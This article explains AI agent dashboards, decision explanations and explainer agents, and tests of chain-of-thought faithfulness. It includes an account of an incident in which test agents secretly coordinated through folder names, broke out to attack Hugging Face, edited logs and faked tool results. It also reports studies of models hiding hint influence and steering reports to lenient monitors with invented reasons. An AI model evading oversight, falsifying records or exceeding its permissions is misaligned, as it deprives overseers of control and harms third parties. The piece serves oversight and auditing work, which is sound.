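# Transparency dashboards, plain-language decision explanations and explainer agents for AI agents

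## What are agent dashboards, decision explanations and explainer agents?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools and acting on the results. A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to write more text. The tools are ordinary programs, such as a web search, a customer database or a payment system, which the model calls by writing a request in a fixed format. When an agent turns down an insurance claim or cancels an order, the customer, the manager and perhaps a regulator will want to know why.

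Organisations have three main tools to account for what an AI agent does. A dashboard displays a record of the agent's actions. A decision explanation, or stated reason, is the agent's own plain-language justification for a decision. An explainer agent is a second AI system that explains or audits the first agent's decisions.

### The agent loop

An agent's input usually holds the operator's instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request. The model writes reasoning text (also called a chain of thought) about what to do next, then a tool call. The surrounding software runs the call and appends the result to the input. The model reads the longer input and writes again, repeating this loop until it produces a final answer instead of another call. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) built two agents that vary this pattern.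 One follows the ReAct design, which interleaves reasoning and tool use in a single loop, and the other plans, acts and then reflects before choosing its next action.

A trace is the recorded sequence of an agent's inputs, tool calls, tool results and messages, along with whatever reasoning text the operator logs. A dashboard uses traces to let people follow a single run, count outcomes over thousands of runs, or inspect a step that looks odd. A stated reason comes from the model that acted, before or after the decision. An explainer agent's account comes from another model, which in the simplest case reads the trace and writes up what happened. Vineis and colleagues' system, for example, turns a trace into a structured report and then turns the report into a short narrative. Other explainer agents rerun the first agent on altered inputs, or read its activations, the numbers it computes internally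 as it processes text.

### A refund refused

Take an invented example. An online shop runs a refund agent, and a customer wants her money back on a pair of headphones. The dashboard shows five steps:

1. The agent checks the customer's identity and finds a match.
2. It looks up the order: headphones, 41 days old, box opened.
3. It reads the refund policy, which guarantees a refund within 30 days on unopened goods and leaves every other request to the agent's discretion.
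4. It runs an eligibility check, which returns "no guaranteed refund, discretionary".
5. It replies to the customer, refusing the refund because the purchase was outside the 30-day window.

This is roughly how a careful refund agent should work. *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of AI judges that grade agents' work, gives its refund agent much the same duties and adds that the agent's reply should state only what its observations support.

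Every entry in the log is correct, and the stated reason agrees with the log. But suppose the customer's message was curt and angry. The shop's engineers rerun the request, changing only the message to a polite one. The agent makes the same four calls and gets the same results, but grants the refund. When they restore the angry message and change the purchase date to 20 days ago, the agent refuses again, this time citing the opened box. Because a language model's output varies from run to run, they repeat both tests many times, and the pattern holds. The agent refused because of the customer's tone, and the purchase date made no difference, although it was correct and in the log.

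Real models respond to this sort of influence. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), a customer asks Steam, the online games shop, to refund a co-op game nine days after buying it and after three hours of play, because an update removed the co-op mode. The policy guarantees a refund only within 14 days and under two hours of play, and sends other requests to discretionary review. The model also reads past cases, each with its recorded decision. When the decision lines were left out, the model approved the refund in none of six tries. The researchers then changed only three decision lines and found that the model's decision moves toward the recorded ones. A trace of such a run would contain those three lines, just as the refund agent's trace contains the angry message. But it would also contain everything else the model read, and it wouldn't show which words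 changed the decision.

The agent's instructions can also matter. *DRIP-R* (2026) tested retail agents on requests where the shop's policy is ambiguous. In all four models, agents with a "direct" persona denied the most requests and agents with a "very helpful" persona denied the fewest, although the association was fairly weak (a Cramér's V of 0.19, on a scale from 0 to 1). This result doesn't measure the effect of the customer's wording. The test to run for that is the one set up in *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), which is to reword a bank complaint without changing its facts and check whether the model still chooses the same remedy (no action, a non-monetary correction or compensation).

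### Faithful, trace-faithful, plausible, monitorable

An explanation is *faithful* if it names the factors that actually caused the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe a faithful interpretation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. The refund agent's stated reason was not faithful, because changing the date did not change the refusal. "I refused because your message was hostile" would have been faithful, but no shop would want its agent to tell a customer that.

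An explanation is *trace-faithful* if it agrees with the recorded trace, whether or not it names the cause. The refund agent's reason is trace-faithful, since the order was 41 days old and the policy does mention 30 days. Vineis and colleagues aim for this property in their explainer and enforce it by requiring a pointer into the trace for every requirement that the report marks as satisfied. (They call such explanations simply "faithful", so the word alone can be ambiguous.) A trace-faithful explanation can still be false if the trace itself is wrong, for example because the logging software saved the wrong purchase date.

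An explanation is *plausible* if a reader finds it convincing. Most customers, and most managers who checked the dashboard, would accept the 30-day reason. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and believes the explanation reflects how the model reasoned.

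A behaviour is *monitorable* if an observer can predict or detect it from what the model writes and does. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) separates this from faithfulness because reasoning text can give a monitor useful evidence without faithfully explaining how the model reached its answer. Suppose the refund agent's reasoning text includes the remark "the customer is being hostile", then compares dates and never connects the remark with the refusal. The text is unfaithful as an explanation, but a monitor can still flag the pattern if the same remark keeps appearing before refusals.

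*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) states that monitoring for dangerous actions would require a model's text to include the incriminating part of its reasoning, in a form that a monitor can read, whenever the model needs reasoning to carry out a misaligned action. This condition covers only actions that need reasoning. A model may not need any to react to a rude message, for example, and then the monitor would have nothing to find in the text.

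### MYCIN read back its rules

Some older programs could explain themselves without raising this difficulty. MYCIN, an expert system from Stanford University in the 1970s, identified the bacteria behind severe infections and recommended antibiotics. It used several hundred if-then rules from medical specialists, working backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism, to the facts it needed to ask about.

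*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation with MYCIN. When the program displays a question about whether the patient acquired the infection in hospital, the doctor types WHY. MYCIN then shows that the answer will help to determine the organism's category, and lists three things already established about the organism, including its gram stain (a standard laboratory test) and its rod shape. It also displays Rule 37, which states that, given those facts, if the patient did not acquire the infection in hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence" (0.8 on MYCIN's certainty scale) that the organism belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae. Typing WHY again moves up the chain of rules to Rule 3, which uses the category to identify the organism. Typing HOW moves down the chain. When the doctor uses it to check how MYCIN established the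 gram stain, the program displays "You said so" and the number of the question.

MYCIN could do this because it kept a "history tree" with a node for each goal. Each node recorded the rules MYCIN tried, whether each rule succeeded and, if not, why it failed. To answer WHY, the program found the rule it was executing and translated it into English with templates. The feature started as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Edward Shortliffe, who wrote the original program, added a command to display the current rule in the programming language LISP, and the team then realized that an English version would give doctors a partial justification for each question MYCIN asked.

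These explanations were faithful but incomplete. Wallis and Shortliffe, in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, call them accurate for a portion of MYCIN's reasoning; a user who wanted the overall scheme had to request every rule. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, found a deeper gap when he tried to teach medical students from the rules. One rule barred prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. The drug deposits in developing bones and blackens permanent teeth, but the rule base omitted this, so MYCIN could cite the rule but not justify it. MYCIN also tried the rules for a goal in the order people had entered them, which had no medical rationale.

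Clancey reports that the physicians also had trouble justifying rules they believed and followed. When his team asked, they very often could not explain why the rules were correct, or gave rationalisations so slow and tentative that they were clearly not describing steps they had consciously taken.

### The Frogger agent borrowed human reasons

In *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues built a system that gives reasons for an agent's moves in the arcade game *Frogger*. They deliberately did not require those reasons to reflect the computation that produced the moves. The idea came from *Rationalization* (2017), which proposed explaining an agent's behaviour "as if a human had performed the behavior".

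The researchers collected explanations for over 2,000 moves by having 60 people play the game and explain their reasoning aloud, with a ten-second pause after each move. A neural network then learned to turn a description of the board and the latest move into a similar explanation. For a step to the right, one version generated the explanation that there were cars to the left and in front, so it needed to move right to avoid them.

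Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that such rationales do not necessarily reveal the agent's true decision process. Joyce Chai, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, made the same point to Communications of the ACM. She said the rationales justify the chosen actions in terms that people can understand, but are not meant to explain the decision process.

In a study with 128 participants, people still rated the network's rationales well above reasons picked at random from the human corpus, though below the best human ones. The statements they rated included one that the rationale helped them understand why the agent behaved as it did. But human players, not an agent, had chosen the five moves shown in the study's videos, so high ratings could not be evidence that the rationales matched an agent's decision process.

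A follow-up with 65 people compared two versions of the generator, one that read the entire board and one that read only a small window around the frog. 48 people said the whole-board version made them more confident in the agent, and 15 chose the other. But the researchers had found that an agent could learn to play the game effectively from a limited window. The whole-board version could therefore give reasons that referred to parts of the board outside such an agent's window.

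### Where a language model's reasons fall

A language model's stated reason is more like a Frogger rationale than a MYCIN rule. The model has learned from many refusals that people wrote and the reasons they gave, and a phrase like "outside the 30-day window" is typical of them. It has no numbered rule for the software to look up and print. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that when systems learn to write explanations from examples of explanations, plausibility dominates and nothing guarantees faithfulness.

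The two systems are not entirely alike, though. The Frogger generator was separate from the player, whereas the same language model refuses the refund and writes the reason, so it might have access to information about the real cause as it writes. Also, reasoning that the model writes before a decision becomes part of the input to that decision. If it writes "the order is 41 days old, so I should refuse", those words may push it towards refusing, and the explanation would then be true partly because the model wrote it. Either effect could occur in some models, or for some kinds of request, and not in others.

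Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They are just as wary of supposedly self-explanatory designs. Some researchers treated attention weights, which show how heavily a network draws on each word, as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on their faithfulness.

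That leaves experiments like the one at the invented shop, in which testers change the factor that the explanation names, see whether the decision changes, and then do the same with the factors it leaves out. Even these are indirect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every test of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions, and conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg would ask how faithful a method is, for which tasks and on which inputs, instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. For example, the refund agent might give reliable reasons when the policy dictates the answer, but unreliable ones whenever the policy lets it choose.

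## What does a dashboard record, and what does it miss?

The refund agent's dashboard showed five steps. To display them, software first had to record each one, link it to the others and store it. Some information gets lost in that process, and some is never logged.

### How a tool call becomes a log entry

Engineers start with instrumentation, which means adding code around the agent to log each operation it performs. The log entry for one operation, such as a call to the model or to a tool, is called a span. It has a name, a start time, an end time and labelled fields.

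OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common names for these fields so that one dashboard can read logs from many vendors' agents. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for each call in which a model generates a response or requests a tool call. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds spans for agents, including one for creating an agent.

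The conventions for model calls still have "Development" status, and the field names keep changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists the recent changes. Software used to log every chat message as a separate event, but long conversations produced so many events that engineers found them hard to search and match up. The chat history now goes either into the span itself or into one separate event. Version 1.41 added a count of reasoning tokens, the units used to measure how much reasoning text a model wrote.

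In OpenTelemetry's example of a logged tool call, a user asks about the weather in Paris. The model requests a tool named "get_weather" with "Paris" as the location, and the tool returns "rainy, 57°F". The request and the result have the same call ID, so software can match them even when an agent has several calls running at once.

The refund agent's order lookup would produce a span along these lines (the values are invented):

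| Field | Value | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Trace ID | 7f3a | Surrounding software |
| Parent span | Refund agent's run | Surrounding software |
| Start and end time | 14:02:11.08 to 14:02:11.31 | Surrounding software |
| Operation | Execute tool | Surrounding software |
| Agent name and version | Refund agent, 3.2 | Surrounding software |
| Call ID | call_81c | Surrounding software |
| Tool name | Look up order | Model |
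| Arguments | Order 5512 | Model |
| Result | Headphones, 41 days old, box opened | Order database |

The first two fields turn separate spans into a trace. Every span in a run has the same trace ID, and each one points to its parent, so the dashboard can draw the run as a tree with the model and tool calls beneath it. If the refund agent passes part of the job to a second agent, that agent's spans join the tree only if the software also passes the trace ID.

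The last two rows matter most to someone who wants to understand a refusal, but they are also the most likely to contain names, addresses and payment details, so many operators omit or redact these fields. Their dashboards can show that the agent looked up an order in 0.23 seconds, but not which order or what the agent found.

### Who wrote the entry?

Fields from the surrounding software are usually good evidence that an event took place, because the agent has no part in writing them, while those from the model are good evidence only of what it wrote.

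Suppose the shop's agent enters "outside 30-day window" in the refund tool's reason field whenever it refuses a refund because the customer was rude. The log accurately records what the agent wrote. If the dashboard then charts a month of these entries as "Refusals by reason", those customers will appear under late requests. The chart counts stated reasons, but a manager would naturally read it as a breakdown of causes.

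The fields also leave out who was responsible for the agent. TinyFish points out that OpenTelemetry's fields for an agent's ID, name and version identify the software that ran. An auditor would also ask who authorised the agent to act, under what constraints, and whether those constraints held. An operator who wants this information has to record it separately.

### What GitLab puts on the screen

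GitLab, a platform where software teams store and review code, has an AI Governance Dashboard that links each agent to a person. The dashboard, in beta as of October 2026, covers GitLab's own agents and outside coding agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex.

Three totals at the top of the screen count the active agents, their sessions and their tool calls, for either the last week or the last 30 days. Each total comes with a day-by-day trend and a comparison with the period before. Below them, a manager can see whether developers are using the agents the company approved and which projects have the most agent activity. For a session with one of GitLab's own agents, the manager can open the developer's prompt and see which model ran, which tools it called and which project it changed.

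These displays are good for answering questions about use and responsibility. For example, a sudden jump in tool calls might reveal that a team adopted a new agent last week. But the count alone doesn't show why it is unusually high, and a run can go badly wrong while the count stays normal. TechTarget similarly points out that a dashboard can show that an agent completed a step but can't prove that the agent should have.

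GitLab's dashboard records outside agents only if someone has run a setup command that installs the logging. GitLab presents the dashboard as an answer to "shadow AI", meaning agents at work in a company's projects that nobody accountable can see, but a developer who uses an agent without the logging could remain as invisible as before. Cursor and Codex sessions also arrive through a background job that runs every 30 minutes, so what a manager sees could be half an hour out of date.

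GitLab can also stream its records to a company's security monitoring system, which is where alerts usually come from. The system checks incoming entries against rules such as "notify the security team if an agent uses an administrator account". People have to think of these rules in advance and decide what to do when an alert arrives.

### Protecting the log from later changes

A log is weak evidence if the people or agents it describes can edit it. Tamper-evident storage makes such edits detectable. It relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing even one character produces a completely different fingerprint, and finding a second text with the same fingerprint is practically impossible.

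The storage software chains these fingerprints together. If *H* is the hash function, *e₃* is the third log entry and *h₂* is the fingerprint stored with the second, the third fingerprint is:

*h₃ = H(e₃, h₂)*

Suppose someone later changes the order's age in the second entry from 41 days to 20. That entry's fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any fingerprint after it. An attacker who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the operator regularly copies the latest fingerprint to a place the attacker can't reach. An auditor who recalculates the chain and gets a different result from that copy knows someone changed the log.

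GitLab lets managers download an "immutable copy" of a session to use as evidence, but GitLab doesn't explain in its announcement how it makes the copy immutable. Immutability protects an entry only after the software stores it, so it can't correct an entry that was false from the start or reveal an event that the software never logged.

### What the records of the Hugging Face breach established

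In the summer of 2026, investigators had to work with both kinds of flaw. In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software vulnerabilities. Some of the agents found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research had spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

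They worked from a copy of the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and raw reasoning text. The agents had improvised the board by writing messages into the names of folders on an internal server that OpenAI used to supply software packages. METR found that about 1,200 agents used it to send over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

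Even these counts required interpretation. The copy of the board held about 1.2 million entries, but over a million of them were fragments of fewer than 6,000 files that the agents had split up to send. A dashboard that counted each entry as a message would have overstated the number of messages more than tenfold. Counts of behaviour depended even more on definitions. Under a narrow definition, at least 20% of the agents expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%.

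The investigators could reconstruct the order of events well, though not perfectly. OpenAI's report has a table of key events timed to the minute, but the transcripts METR received had only approximate start and end times, and no times for the actions in between. METR estimated those times and checked its method against 20 tool calls whose exact times OpenAI could retrieve. One apparent act of tampering still seemed to predate the message board, and METR concluded that probably either the transcript was out of order, the time was wrong, or no tampering had taken place.

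To find out how much was missing, METR drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant board activity, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of what agents did on the board. An operator with two independent records of the same events can use this test to find gaps that it couldn't detect from one log alone.

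Some of the missing activity was lost when an agent's container (the isolated environment in which it ran) crashed and reset, wiping the most recent part of its transcript. Some communication went through other channels, such as files on an outside service. METR's scans suggest that these channels carried only a small share of the relevant messages, which is reassuring about this investigation. But the board itself was an unlogged channel until somebody realised that the folder names were messages.

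### Some agents faked their own log entries

The agents had a reason to care about their records because they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved each task in the intended way. According to METR, OpenAI was not running such a check.

Many agents edited or deleted the log files they could reach, but this didn't affect the transcripts METR read because a separate mechanism had written them. This is good evidence for keeping logging software out of reach of the agent it records.

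But some agents also learned to fake the results of their tool calls. In one test, an agent ran a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST" instead. METR found clear evidence of faked calls in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the faked calls were small, obvious tests, and the transcripts show the agents preparing for them beforehand. METR looked for subtler cases and found none, but could not rule them out.

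A chain of fingerprints would not have exposed "SPOOFTEST", because the false result was the first version that anyone stored. The distinction between fields from the model and fields from the software was also unreliable here, because once an agent controls the component that reports a tool's result, the result is only as trustworthy as the agent.

OpenAI's report seems to contradict this finding. It states that none of the attempts the company observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs its graders or monitors see. OpenAI may have meant different logs or different attempts, and METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing its own. Still, METR describes specific faked results in transcripts that OpenAI supplied, so at least some of the records investigators relied on contained false results.

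OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to systems that ran the server. METR considers it unlikely that the agents altered the board in any important way, but can't exclude it. If OpenAI had been sending fingerprints of the board to a separate system since early July, it could have settled the question by recalculating them from the copy and comparing the two sets.

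### How investigators inferred a motive

The records showed that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, but people had to interpret them to work out why. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets. OpenAI's August report similarly said that they were trying to cheat by finding solutions. METR, however, concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

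METR reached this view by having AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of recruitment. These analysis agents tagged every motive that they found in the reasoning text, and one agent could have several:

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
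| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the program under test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the analysis agents had to choose a main motive for each agent, they chose interest in the scorer for around 60% of agents and interest in solutions or earlier attempts for roughly 30%. METR did not have time to check these tags carefully and considers the two motives hard to tell apart. For example, an agent that wanted records of earlier attempts might have been looking for a solution or for how the scorer graded attempts.

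The agents' existing ability to produce correct answers is stronger evidence for METR's reading. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to do this for any task, but they did not submit the answers because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. Another stolen answer would not have solved that problem, but information about the scorer might have.

Even so, a single motive may oversimplify the agents' reasons. METR found that agents often had no clear idea of how the attack would help, and hoped to come across something interesting. One agent that coordinated much of the attack reasoned that even records of failed attempts could contain new ideas. The tags are also based on the agents' reasoning text, which may not reflect their motives reliably.

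### Options, causes and missing reasoning text

A trace records what an agent did. If a refund agent never thought of offering store credit, the trace won't mention it, so nothing will prompt a reader to consider it. To notice the omission, the reader has to think of store credit and then search the trace for it.

METR searched all its transcripts for agents that considered reporting the hacking or cheating to a human, and found between three and six real examples. None of these agents alerted anyone. According to an analysis agent, some dismissed reporting as outside their task and others saw no easy way to do it. The search can show that the remaining agents did not write about reporting, but it can't rule out that the possibility affected their decisions.

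The record often shows what happened but not why. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including the main coordinators of the attack. METR doesn't know the cause but suspects that some outside process ended their runs.

Patterns across many runs can suggest a cause. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's evaluations. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. Being stuck on them probably led agents to look for other ways to complete them.

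After the incident, OpenAI went further and tested a possible cause. It measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. This is the same method as rerunning the refund request with a polite message, but OpenAI changed the software and instructions together, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

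Other causes arise during training. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to ask whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs that reinforced it. OpenAI found such cases. In one training task, an agent was rewarded for breaking out of its intended limits to change the time on a social media post, and the log of a later run would not contain that reward.

Reasoning text might fill some of these gaps, but many customers never see it. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it withheld the raw reasoning from users and showed them a model-written summary instead. A customer's dashboard can therefore show that a model wrote 4,000 tokens of reasoning before refusing a refund, but not include any of the original text.

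The METR investigation shows some ways a summary written by a model can go wrong. One agent had submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository and labelled it "diagnostics". The analysis agent that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent, which METR asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the concern. METR found that the model it used for analysis often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In another case, an analysis agent made up differences between two sets of transcripts and reported them.

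These results don't show how accurate a typical reasoning summary is, because METR gives no overall error rate and the write-ups covered very long transcripts, which are harder to summarize than a few paragraphs of reasoning. METR could catch the errors because it also had the raw text. A customer who receives only the summary can't make that comparison and has to rely on the provider to measure its accuracy.

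Even METR's readers face a version of this problem, because OpenAI limited the report to 30 snippets of raw reasoning text to protect its intellectual property. METR paraphrased the other snippets and marked where it was unsure what the agent had meant.

### Ten weeks from the first message to the discovery

Better records might not have stopped the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI already had records that pointed to trouble. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The dates in OpenAI's report show how this happened.

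Agents posted their first message on the package server on 12 May. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using the server as a message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw agents exchanging messages through the server, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run.

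On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the server. An alert the next day led responders to evidence that agents had gained administrator-level control. OpenAI rebuilt the server, fixed the flaw it knew about and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand its significance. A new board was running on 8 July, and agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

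Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked the company whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. A further alert on 19 July led OpenAI to examine its systems again, and on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation. It had also seen the name of OpenAI's server and the same account on the outside service.

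OpenAI took nine days from the start of the intrusion, and almost ten weeks from the first message on the board, to connect the intrusion with its own agents. For most of that time, the delay arose because different people held different parts of the evidence and those who knew about the board did not treat it as an emergency, not because log entries were missing. Comparing two companies' records finally revealed the connection.

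OpenAI has since extended its automated monitoring of reasoning text from mainly internal coding work to training and evaluation runs. It claims the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be right, but OpenAI built the system knowing what it needed to catch. The June alert also reached people in time, but they let the run continue. Under the new rules, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

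### Proposals for a minimum record

*Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that operators keep a "Minimal Explanation Packet" for every important decision. The packet has four main parts: a summary of the agent's plan, the inputs and outputs of its tools, fingerprints of the evidence it used, and an entry on policy and fairness. Auditors would then have one standard bundle to read instead of having to search through scattered logs. The proposal comes from a survey of existing research, and the researchers leave testing it with deployed systems and users to future work.

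TechTarget focuses more on the people who work with an agent, and argues for a "decision trail". Its main example is hiring, where software may interview a candidate and summarise the answers before a manager decides. An ordinary audit trail records whether the manager approved or rejected the candidate. A decision trail would also include the original answers, the summary the manager saw, any uncertainty the software flagged, and what the manager accepted or changed. An investigator could then check whether the summary left out anything that might have changed the decision.

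Both proposals would have helped the invented shop. Its engineers would have had the order record, the policy text and the customer's message in one place, and could have checked that nobody had edited them. They would have needed to treat the summary of the agent's plan with more caution, because a model would probably have written it and it could repeat the 30-day reason. To record the cause, the shop would have to attach the results of a test, such as the rerun with the polite message.

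## Do an agent's stated reasons match what drove its actions?

The shop's engineers worked out why their agent refused the refund by changing the customer's tone and seeing the decision change. They could run this test only because someone suspected the tone. Researchers often avoid having to guess by introducing the cause themselves.

### Planting a hint

A hint test starts with a multiple-choice question. The researchers record the model's answer, then ask again with an addition that points to a different option, such as a note that a professor favours option C. If the model now picks C, and it reliably picked something else before, the note caused the change. The researchers then count how often the model's reasons mention the note:

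*mention rate = changed answers whose reasons mention the hint ÷ all changed answers*

They leave out answers that stayed the same, because in those cases the hint had no visible effect for the model to report.

Turpin and colleagues used this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they arranged the example questions in the prompt so that the correct answer was always (A). The models were then more likely to answer (A) on a new question, but their explanations didn't mention the pattern.

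In 2025, Anthropic tested whether reasoning models, which are trained to write out long reasoning before they answer, mention the hints they use in answering. Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used it, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%, according to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian publication Exame. Anyone who relied on the written reasoning would have missed the hint's influence in most of those cases.

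Those models are now well over a year old, and newer ones fall for planted hints less often. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) call this the "vanishing signal problem", because a hint test has little to measure if hints rarely change a model's answers. A low number of changed answers shows that hints rarely sway the model, but not that its stated reasons are any more faithful when something else does.

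Small models still change their answers in response to hints often enough to study. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) put 398 questions to DeepSeek-14B, a model whose weights anyone can download. On 112 of them, it chose a wrong answer that the prompt attributed to an expert. In one case, the model first answered correctly that Pope Urban II's remarks about Jerusalem concerned pilgrimage. It switched to trade routes when the prompt attributed that answer to a Stanford professor, but not when the user suggested it.

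In a small selected set of these reasoning texts, 73% mentioned the expert. The difference from 25% and 39% isn't evidence that reasoning text has become more faithful, because the models, hints and selection of cases all differ.

Measuring how often a model mentions a hint can exaggerate unfaithfulness. Exame also describes a 2026 study in which Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that a hint can shape the model's written steps even if the model never names it. For example, a refund agent might respond to a rude message by listing every possible ground for refusal without mentioning the rudeness. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed for not mentioning the hint passed other tests of faithfulness.

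The test can also count an answer as a success when the model mentions the hint but misstates its effect. For example, a model might write "a professor favours C, but I will judge for myself" and then pick C because of the professor. Li and colleagues therefore treat a mention as a sign that the model acknowledged the hint, not as evidence of how the hint affected its answer.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports more recent tests of this kind, which add something to a model's input and check whether a second model can detect its influence. In a set of health questions called "Patient Opinion", the addition shifted Astra's answers over many runs, but the reasoning text appeared to give an independent rationale. The influence was harder to detect in Astra's reasoning text than in that of the older GPT-5.6 Sol, even when OpenAI compared texts of similar length. Yet Astra's final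 answers to the same questions cited the addition more often than Sol's did. An operator would therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether Astra was more open than Sol about the influence, depending on whether they tested only the final answers or only the reasoning text.

### Reasons in a tool call

Agents also give reasons when they call tools, and researchers can test these reasons by changing which tools are available. In *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) gave four models tools for reporting their own misbehaviour, including answers swayed by a hint. A model could report to an AI or human monitor, and had to fill in a field explaining its choice. When reporting was optional, the models reported only about 16% of the cases that a separate judge model considered worth reporting.

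When the instructions required or rewarded a tool call, most models strongly preferred the AI monitor. They wrote that it was more efficient and would avoid burdening people, although the tool descriptions mentioned neither advantage. The researchers then replaced the single human monitor with three human monitors, labelled junior, senior and lead, and kept the descriptions otherwise identical. Of the three, the junior monitor received the most calls, the senior far fewer and the lead almost none.

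Golchin and Wetter conclude that the models chose whichever monitor they perceived as most lenient and made up the reasons about efficiency. An agent that really wanted to avoid burdening people would also go to a junior before a lead, so the pattern across the three human monitors doesn't settle this. But one model, gpt-oss-120b, moved most of its calls from the AI monitor to the junior human, which is hard to reconcile with a preference for efficiency. A cleaner test would vary strictness and workload separately, for example by offering a strict monitor with time to spare and a lenient one with a long queue.

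### Editing the reasoning text

If an agent's reasoning text drives its decision, changing the text should change the decision. Lanham and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) by cutting the text short, inserting mistakes or rewording it. The models depended on their reasoning much more for some tasks than for others.

Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, applied the idea to an agent built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024:

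1. The agent answers a question, and the software saves its reasoning steps and its answer, *a*.
2. Another model rewrites the first step so that it contradicts the original.
3. The agent continues from the altered step, writing new later steps and a new answer, *a\**.
4. A scoring model rates how similar the two answers are in meaning, from 0 to 1. This rating is *S*.

The agent's sensitivity to the edit is:

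*φ = 1 − S(a, a\*)*

In one run, Khanzadeh replaced the first step of an answer about global warming with a denial that people cause climate change. The final answer hardly changed (*S* = 0.97, so *φ* = 0.03). Final answers stayed essentially the same in 92% of general knowledge cases and 96% of science cases, but in only 20% of mathematics cases.

This difference makes sense, because a model can recall that people are warming the climate but usually has to work out a sum. The percentages are weak evidence, though. Khanzadeh describes a set of 500 questions but discusses an audit of only 30 reasoning texts, with an overall rate of 77%. The rates by subject can't all come from those 30 texts, because a rate that rounds to 96% needs at least 23 cases and one that rounds to 92% needs at least 12 more, for a total of 35.

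An unchanged answer also doesn't prove that the agent ignored its written reasoning. Khanzadeh takes it as proof that the reasoning is "theater", steps written for show after the model had settled on its answer. But he also reports that the agent often noticed the contradiction in a later step and returned to its original view. In those runs, the agent may have relied on its reasoning text, including the correction.

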